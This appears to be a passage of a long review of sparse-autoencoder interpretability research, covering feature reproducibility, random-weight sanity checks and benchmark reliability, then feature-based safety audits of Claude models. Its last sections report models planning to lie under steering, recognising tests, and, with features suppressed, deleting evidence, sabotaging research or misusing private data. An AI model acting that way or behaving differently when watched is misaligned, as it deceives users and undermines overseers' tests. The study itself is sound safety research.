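A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Someone looking for a single New York City feature would wrongly conclude that the dictionary had lost the information.

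Robert_AIZI compared Anthropic's lists of safety-related features for two dictionaries to check whether dictionaries of different sizes find the same important features. Of the 22 features listed for the 1-million dictionary, 7 had a related feature in the list for the 34-million one. Robert_AIZI took this as evidence that autoencoders do not find a consistent set of features. A commenter objected that the lists were not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a search of the larger dictionary would find at least some of the others. Robert_AIZI replied that the lists contained neatly matched pairs, which suggested that someone had looked for counterparts. The count is weak evidence about the dictionaries because nobody outside Anthropic could run the search.

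### Taking an Einstein feature apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that large dictionaries often replace broad features with less basic ones, so splitting may not be harmless. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so two are active on a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one is active. Training favours the second dictionary because it is sparser, even though "blue square" is less basic than "blue" or "square".

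The researchers first inserted features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, which meant they added something new. Others made it worse, which meant they mostly duplicated what was already there. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Other features overlapped with several features in the smaller dictionary, as a feature for "blue square" would overlap with features for "blue" and "square".

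To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's features. Its training data consisted of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it had to rebuild each direction from a set of only 2,304 parts, using about four on average. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts with these labels:

- science and scientists
- famous people
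- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words that start with a capital E

A basic unit should not break down into parts shared with other features. An "Einstein" feature from a large autoencoder did break down this way, and "scientist" was one of its parts. The parts resembled the features that a small autoencoder learns directly from GPT-2. Whether "Einstein" or "scientist" counts as a unit therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

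The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the remaining 45% of the variance. Related concepts can also have similar directions without the model building one from the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that features share structure, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

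### Features that survive in larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of basic units in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each concept has one direction and that only a few concepts are present at a time. From this they prove that a dictionary with a suitable number of active features recovers the most common concepts first, and that larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones.

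The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave an overlap of at most 15%.

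The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. This happened with a feature for words that start with "a", which became less accurate at medium sizes and then recovered. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the drop in accuracy disappeared. They suspect that splitting mainly results from allowing too few active features, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that most public autoencoders are too sparse.

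These are the best results so far for basic units, but nearly a third of the small dictionary's features did not persist, and vectors for whole texts may behave differently from a language model's activations at each token. The remedy may also make dictionaries less reproducible, because increasing the number of active features had that effect on TopK dictionaries in all three studies that varied this number and compared seeds.

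### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order. A ring spans a plane, so no single direction can represent it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that moving an activation around this ring changes which months the model predicts.

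Two autoencoders can describe such a ring equally well without sharing a feature. Suppose the months lie 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. Run A learns three features, which point at January, May and September, and run B learns three that point at March, July and November. The closest features in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none count as shared. Yet both runs reconstruct every month exactly, as these three examples show:

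| Month | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.00 × January | 1.00 × November + 1.00 × March |
| February | 1.15 × January + 0.58 × May | 0.58 × November + 1.15 × March |
| March | 1.00 × January + 1.00 × May | 1.00 × March |

The runs are also equally sparse over the whole year. Someone might label Run A's January feature "winter" because it is active from October to April, and Run B's March feature "spring" because it is active from December to June. Neither run is wrong, but a researcher with only one of them might conclude that the model divides the year into that run's seasons.

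A tight limit on active features makes splitting unavoidable. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a concept fills d dimensions and only k features can be active for it, with k smaller than d, then

number of features needed ≥ C × (t / ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here t is the size of the activation, ε is the largest error allowed, and C is a constant independent of the error. For a ring, d is 2. If only one feature can be active at a time and the error can be at most 10% of the radius, an autoencoder needs 32 features to cover the ring. Halving the allowed error raises this to 63. If two features can be active at once, three are enough to reconstruct the ring perfectly.

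A penalty on activation strength encourages splitting by itself. Reconstructing a unit-length point halfway between two perpendicular features takes a total activation of 1.41, but a new feature pointing straight at it needs only 1. In an existing autoencoder for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 features that responded to the names of months. Their design uses small subspaces instead of single directions, and one subspace contained the complete ring of months. On GPT-2, the design reduced absorption but reconstructed the activations less well.

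In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar curved structures for colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that runs with different seeds may produce "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same structure. But in practice, they found that autoencoders often cover part of a curve with many redundant features and divide another part more finely than necessary. Such a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be a poor guide to how the model organises a concept.

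### Subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared structure among the unstable features, those that do not recur across runs. They found the subspace that best contained the directions of one run's unstable features. This subspace also closely fitted the unstable features of other runs. The unstable features of different runs therefore covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently, as in the example with the months.

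However, the region is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768 (59% to 65%). Agreement between two runs on a region this large rules out little, unlike agreement on a plane for the months. The researchers also say their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

There is stronger evidence that unstable features matter less to the model. Removing a set of stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" also appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones. But unstable features fired less than half as often on average. A feature for something rare and dangerous could matter a great deal on the few texts where it fires but barely affect an average over ordinary text.

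### More training data

Extra data makes features more reproducible long after other measures have levelled off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B activations with ones trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to the full-data result at 25 million tokens. The share of matching features was still low and rising:

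| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Gerasimov and colleagues tracked feature stability across seeds for up to 10 billion training tokens. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly, while the share of unstable ones levelled off at about 8%. More data can reduce seed dependence, but it seems unlikely to remove it from standard TopK training.

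### Wrong features or equally good ones

A feature that appears in only one run can still be accurate. It may describe part of a ring that another run divides differently, or a rare concept that the other run had no room for. In both cases, it is a mistake to treat one dictionary as the list of the model's concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break activations down, not an exhaustive list of the features a model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a useful breakdown is more useful if it is stable, and that anyone who bases a safety claim on a feature should have to show that stability.

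Some features that don't recur are probably artifacts, but none of these studies measures how many. Researchers could check whether a few features in another run together fire on the same text and add up to the same direction. If so, the two runs describe the same thing in different ways. Otherwise, the other run may have missed something real, and removing the original feature from the model's activations would show whether the model depends on it.

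Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction error. Estimating stability need not require many training runs. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would recur, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its nearest neighbours. The researchers were surprised that features in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

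A feature that recurs in every run does not necessarily match one of the model's concepts. Training favours both the feature that mixes "bridge" with "fog" and the "starts with S" feature that does not fire on "short", so these faults should appear with every seed. A recurring feature is unlikely to be an accident of its starting weights, but it may reflect a bias that all the runs share.

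## Autoencoders with random parts that score nearly as high

Autoencoders trained with different seeds may agree only because they share a bias, so some researchers have used random parts to test more directly whether features match anything the language model learned. If good scores depend on finding the model's own features, an autoencoder should score much worse when researchers keep it from learning properly or train it on a language model that has learned nothing.

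### Random directions and random firing patterns

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with about 74,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained some in the usual way and restricted others in one of three ways:

- Fixed directions: every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, so training can change when a feature fires but not what it adds to the reconstruction.
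- Nearly fixed directions: a decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- Fixed firing patterns: the encoder weights keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these versions on reconstruction and three other tests. For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 randomly chosen features based on the passages that activated each one most strongly, then used each label to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how well a classifier can detect the concept using that feature alone.

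Causal editing starts from a fact such as "Paris is in France". The researchers copy some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for keeping the other facts unchanged.

These are the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

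| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly fixed directions | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed firing patterns | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparison uses the best restricted version for each test. The version with nearly fixed directions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72. The version with fixed directions scored 0.69 for sparse probing, against 0.72. No restricted version came close to full training on every test. Fixed directions did much worse at causal editing, and only about 30% of the features with fixed firing patterns had an interpretability score above 0.7.

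Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions behind the 0.69 score from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the draw already favoured the directions in which Gemma's activations vary most. When all directions were equally likely, the score was 0.67.

Choosing the best version for each test is still fair for the researchers' purpose, because people cite each of these scores as evidence that features are meaningful, and a score that a partly random autoencoder can match is weak evidence. It would not be a fair way to argue that training achieves nothing. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Its lead over nearly fixed directions also grew from 0.06 to 0.13 when the probe could use five features instead of one.

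### Tests that ignore a feature's direction

An autoencoder with fixed directions can still learn a great deal, because training can change its encoder. The interpretability score and sparse probing depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this with a public autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. He shuffled the decoder directions among the features and, in a separate test, replaced all the weights with random ones while keeping L0 the same.

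| Autoencoder | Interpretability | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to interpretability or probing, but it ruined causal editing. A high interpretability score is therefore evidence about which texts activate a feature, but not about the feature's direction. Anyone who wants to steer a model with the feature needs to test its direction separately, as Anthropic did with its Golden Gate Bridge feature.

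The fully random autoencoder did clearly worse than the original on all three tests, so training does raise the scores. But it still scored 0.694 for interpretability, and Chanin warns that people could mistake such an autoencoder for a weak but meaningful one.

Sparse probing scores can be high without any learned concept, partly because the dictionary is so large. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Suppose none of 73,728 features was made to represent a concept, but each happens to be slightly more or less active on texts that contain it. If these differences follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.2 standard deviations of the feature's activation, two thirds of the features would classify texts correctly less than 54% of the time. The best feature would differ by about 0.87 standard deviations and classify about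 67% of texts correctly, close to the scores in the experiment.

Causal editing can also succeed without a feature for each fact. The test uses a trained mask to select which activations to copy. With tens of thousands of features to select from, training may find a combination that works even if no single feature represents "country" alone.

An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 on causal editing, the average of no credit for the intended fact and full credit for leaving the others alone. On Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.527, barely above that level. One restricted autoencoder scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing. On a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These near-ties are therefore poor evidence about features. The 0.73 in the main experiment is well above 0.5.

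### How random is a cosine similarity of 0.8?

In two of the three headline results, the directions could move from their random starts. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows an angle of up to 37 degrees from the start, which Korznikov and colleagues consider very close for a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within that angle of any of the 73,728 random starts is below 1 in 10³¹⁵.

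A feature can still learn much of a direction without reaching it. At the limit, its direction is

0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

where both parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The learned part makes up 36% of the squared length and can point anywhere perpendicular to the start. If the concept's true direction is also perpendicular to the start, the feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Most studies would not count that as a match, but it is nearly 30 times the typical similarity of random directions.

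Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The bottom row shows the version with fixed directions, this time drawn uniformly from all possible directions, as in the other restricted rows.

| Lowest cosine similarity allowed | Largest angle | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Any | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
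| 0.90 | 26° | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0° | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The largest change comes in the last step, after 0.95, although the researchers emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fall between 0.80 and 0.95. Letting the directions turn by just 18 degrees raises the variance explained from 43% to 69% and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, so the small learned part matters a lot. "Partly learned" describes these directions better than "random", and the 0.73 for causal editing does not show that random directions edit facts as well as trained ones.

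The researchers have a separate reason to doubt that good reconstruction requires well-learned directions. After 5% of one ordinary training run, most of the autoencoder's directions were still close to their random starting values, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They suggest that the encoder mainly learns to choose useful combinations from a large collection of random directions, but say they have not confirmed this.

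### Features of untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder. For each Pythia model they used, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders on the finished model, on the model before any training, and on two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. One of these two versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

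As a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

A language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to predict whether the feature fires on marked tokens in other passages. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which is consistent with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model.

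The features themselves were less alike than their scores. In the random models, most fired on one token or a few. These examples come from the largest model:

| Language model | Layer | Token | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | "trainers" | Tennis coaches, medical simulators, sports shoes |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 28 | "lat" | "latimes", "superlativeness", the writer Dovlatov |
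| Random weights and embeddings | 20 | "Stark" | Starkville, Tony Stark, Stark Raving Solutions |

A label that names the token would predict a "trainers" feature almost perfectly. But the feature does not separate coaches from shoes, which one would expect it to do if the model had learned what the word means. The automatic labels could also be bad. For example, the label for the "Stark" feature described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

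### How text alone produces tidy features

A model with random weights still receives real text, which is sparse because each passage contains only a few of the many words in a language. Every occurrence of the token "trainers" also enters the residual stream as the same vector. Later layers add to this vector, but part of it usually remains, so an autoencoder can represent activations more efficiently by giving a common token its own feature. The control removes this consistency and reduces the score to chance, which is strong evidence that consistent token vectors produce most of the tidy features in random models.

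Random layers don't necessarily destroy such structure. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, and a random matrix W multiplies it:

x = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Wx = Σᵢ zᵢ (W dᵢ)

Multiplying x by the matrix W changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so the result is as sparse as before. An autoencoder trained on Wx could find the same features with new directions, even though W is untrained.

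This calculation leaves out the non-linear steps in real layers, so Heap and colleagues passed synthetic data and word vectors through small random networks. The outputs were often easier to reconstruct from a few features than the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise with no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve the sparsity already in the text. The researchers do not settle which effect matters more in a full language model.

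A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued in defence that random models can score well without having any complex features, because a label such as "fires on this token" is the easiest kind to write and to check. The commenter also pointed to a feature that tracks a token's position, which they would not expect to find in a random model, and quoted Bricken and colleagues' own test with random weights. The test produced many single-token features, such as one for "span", and others that fired on arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts like code and made little sense.

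The results of Heap and colleagues support this defence. They measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in random models. In random models, features that fired on more varied tokens generally had worse labels. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their labels well.

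This suggests an easy extra check for a label: testing whether the feature fires on the concept when the usual words are missing. The check matters most in early layers. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million features in five models, found that single-token features are concentrated in layer 0. Token identity alone does not easily explain a feature like Anthropic's, which is deep in a trained model and responds to bridges in several languages and in photographs.

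Results might also differ for text where concepts don't correspond to rare words. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything sparse in the written moves.

### Three thousand known features

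Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with an autoencoder's. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made synthetic 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true features with random directions. Each activation contained 20 features on average. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if an autoencoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

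In the easier setting, where all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three out of 3,200).

The other setting was more like real text, with some features present in about one activation in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

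A large dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its directions are wrong, because it has so many of them. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given vector will usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, and so account for 12% of its squared length. If each of 19 further directions accounted for 8% of what was left, the 20 together would account for 82%. But the closest match to a true feature would also have a similarity of only about 0.34, far too low for the feature to count as recovered.

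TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the activations contained enough information to find the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK had no such advantage on Gemma 2 2B, where its restricted versions again scored close to the fully trained one.

This test packs its features unusually tightly, so its low recovery rates should not be taken as estimates for real language models. Suppose each feature present has a strength of 1, and an encoder looks for each feature along its true direction. Overlap with the 20 features present gives an absent feature a random score with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then score above 1, which is twice the number of features present.

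*SynthSAEBench*, the larger synthetic benchmark on which supervised probes beat autoencoders, has much less interference. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. The same calculation gives a spread of 0.21, and only about one activation in 60 would have any absent feature scoring above 1. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 features were independent, but *SynthSAEBench* includes related features, such as "dog" and "golden retriever", where the narrower one is present only if the broader one is.

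Reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery in *SynthSAEBench* too. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which repeatedly choose the feature that best fits what remains of the activation, reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly. With the features packed more tightly, they explained even more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They were apparently exploiting accidental overlaps, as in the example with random directions.

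The two studies found different designs to be best. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. With an L0 of 20, TopK's average similarity to the true features was 0.64, and Matryoshka's was 0.31. The original experiments did not include plain TopK, and the training settings and measures of recovery also differed. The ranking evidently depends on such details, so neither result is a good reason to trust the labels from one design over another.

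### How reliable the benchmarks are

Low-quality tests could explain why random versions score so well. In May 2026, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. He repeated the tests on the same autoencoder, tracked how the scores changed during training, and checked some of the tests against the known true features in *SynthSAEBench*.

Two measures failed more than one of these checks. Both involve switching off the features most closely associated with something:

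- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one that learned to recognise professions from biographies in which all the doctors were men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the features most associated with gender are off.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. It measures how much more one classifier suffers than the others when the features most important to it are off.

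When the tests switched off 500 features, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on. SCR's correlation with how well autoencoders recovered the true directions was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. With ten features off, TPP had essentially no correlation with recovery (−0.03), and a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

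The most reliable measure was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the usual five. Ordinary sparse probing also tracked the recovery of true directions fairly well, but its scores can bunch near the maximum. When the probe could use 16 features to detect a single true feature, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although the autoencoders' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

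The audit could not check the interpretability score or causal editing against known features. The score requires natural-language text and editing requires a real language model, but the synthetic benchmark has neither. The score people most often use to support labels therefore remains untested against known features.

Chanin also calculated how large a difference between two autoencoders must be before it is unlikely to come from noise in the test. He ran each test five times on one autoencoder and found the standard deviation s of the scores. If someone tests two autoencoders once each, then

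smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × s

The factor allows for noise in both scores and for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five runs.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Interpretability, 1,000 features | 0.839 | 0.016 |
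| SCR, ten features off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features off | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features off | 0.351 | 0.086 |

By this standard, the interpretability gap between 0.87 and 0.90 looks real, but Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 features. When Chanin tested a smaller autoencoder, the standard deviation was 0.003 with 1,000 features and 0.010 with 200, which would put the threshold for 200 features at about 0.04, above the 0.03 gap. The test is therefore too noisy to show either that full training gives better labels or that the restricted version is just as good.

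The thresholds also cover only the noise from repeating a test, and training adds more. Chanin's five runs of causal editing had a standard deviation of 0.001. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the editing scores of fully trained autoencoders had a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds, so a difference of 0.004 would not show which training method is better. Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka designs, with three seeds each, and could tell them apart with any confidence on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction.

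Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new autoencoder should also train the restricted versions with the same data and settings, and report the gap on each test. A large gap would be better evidence of learned features than a high score alone. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues likewise claim only that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

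## Features as evidence in audits of released models

Benchmarks compare whole dictionaries, but a safety audit can depend on what a single feature does in one model. That feature might be named after something like deception or secrecy. Anthropic has used features in this way to assess its models before release.

### Deception, power-seeking and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet

The dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet also have features for sycophantic praise, manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Many of the top examples that Templeton and colleagues print read like film dialogue or forum posts. The treacherous-turns feature fires on text about a company that introduces advertisements once its platform is dominant. The biding-time feature fires on text about people who must endure humiliation because their army is too weak.

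Steering produced behaviour that matched the labels. With the secrecy feature set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. With the sycophantic praise feature set to five times its maximum, Sonnet lavished praise on someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

Templeton and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading much into the existence of these features. Sonnet's training text contains many descriptions of betrayal, sycophancy and killer robots, so it would be surprising if the model had no representation of them. Knowing about lies is also different from being able to lie, and both are different from lying. The researchers think the features' existence alone should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous models are, and that it is more interesting to ask when the features activate.

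A feature's activation can be ambiguous too. When the researchers asked Sonnet about itself, the active features included ones for destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. They point out that a feature for harmful AI might activate while a model is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

They also studied a false statement that Sonnet made without any feature being changed. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, which its architecture does not allow, and Sonnet claimed to have done so. They saw that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. An auditor who watched only the deception features might have missed the most useful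 clue, because the conflict feature is not named after deception.

### Signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a document of test results that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release. A white-box audit examines a model's internal activity as well as its answers.

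The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a situation is a test. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely go on to misbehave. If it also recognised tests without saying so, its good results might not carry over to real use.

The researchers trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran the same test scenarios through an early snapshot and the finished model, and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. A language model labeled most of the features. People labeled the ones of special interest, using the texts that activate each feature and the output tokens that its direction promotes. Four features stood out:

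- "Fake or suspicious content" fires on false statements and invented terms, and promotes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".
- "Fictional content and entities" promotes "fictional".
- "Machine-generated text" fires on boilerplate and nonsense, and promotes "lorem", from the standard placeholder text.
- "Rationalism and AI safety" fires on discussions of AI safety and on text about websites such as LessWrong.

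None of these labels mentions a test, so treating the features as signs of evaluation awareness requires a further inference. Many of the scenarios were artificial, and a feature for machine-generated text should fire on machine-written text. The rise in activation between snapshots is better evidence than the activation itself. In the main set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, which were identical for both snapshots, so the change must come from the model. On ordinary documents, activations barely changed.

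The full rankings are harder to interpret than the four examples. The ten features that rose most on the main set include features for word fragments, colons after JSON field names, and JavaScript code. On a set of scenarios about financial crime, the feature that rose most had the human-written label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". The feature was probably not detecting sexual role-play in business emails. It may respond to role-play in general, which would make the label too narrow, or to something else entirely. Anthropic did not use this feature in its later experiments, but the same procedure produced the label "fake or suspicious content".

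### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the features

The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions. These included the four features above and six others, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". The remaining four directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on the other.

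The tests of this effect used scenarios designed to draw the model into doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The main set had 100 of these "honeypots", and the research sabotage set had 50 prompts.

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
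| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots, but only some of these suppressions led to misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering. Anthropic therefore concluded that evaluation awareness explains part but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

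The researchers also tried suppression in longer conversations, where another model set up situations to provoke bad behaviour. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one conversation, the model being tested trained a classifier on private user data marked "Do Not Use", and wrote that doing so broke the rules. In most cases of misconduct, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the researchers saw no sign that it was pursuing bad goals of its own.

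As a control, they suppressed ten random features at the same strength. Mentions of tests fell by less than in the main experiment, and the model took no misaligned actions on the honeypots. This is good evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave, though ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all features could cause misconduct, ten random ones would include none of these about 6% of the time.

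The control leaves open what the suppressed directions represent. The feature "Fake or suspicious content" promotes the word "fraud", and many of the scenarios involve falsified records or destroyed evidence. A model that is less able to detect fraud might go along with it whether or not it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions may combine evaluation awareness with alignment, but considers this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' examples seem to concern good and bad behaviour. The direction from the fictional and real prompts supports Anthropic's view, because those prompts don't mention fraud, yet suppressing the direction also increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in the longer conversations.

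Another difficulty is that the researchers subtracted a fixed amount of each direction, regardless of how active the feature was. If a feature contributes 2 units and the researchers subtract 10, the result is −8. The feature can never produce that value itself, and its label doesn't describe what the value means.

Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. It sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier snapshot that occasionally misbehaved. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the four features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when the researchers measured them on the prompts alone. The features' activity without steering therefore explains little of the variation in behaviour, even though suppressing some of them can change behaviour.

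One result did not depend on features or labels. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model by changing the scores for each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and larger values exaggerate whatever has changed. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and frequently did so earlier in its answer. This supports the finding that evaluation awareness had grown, but it does not show how that awareness affects behavior.

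### Later system cards

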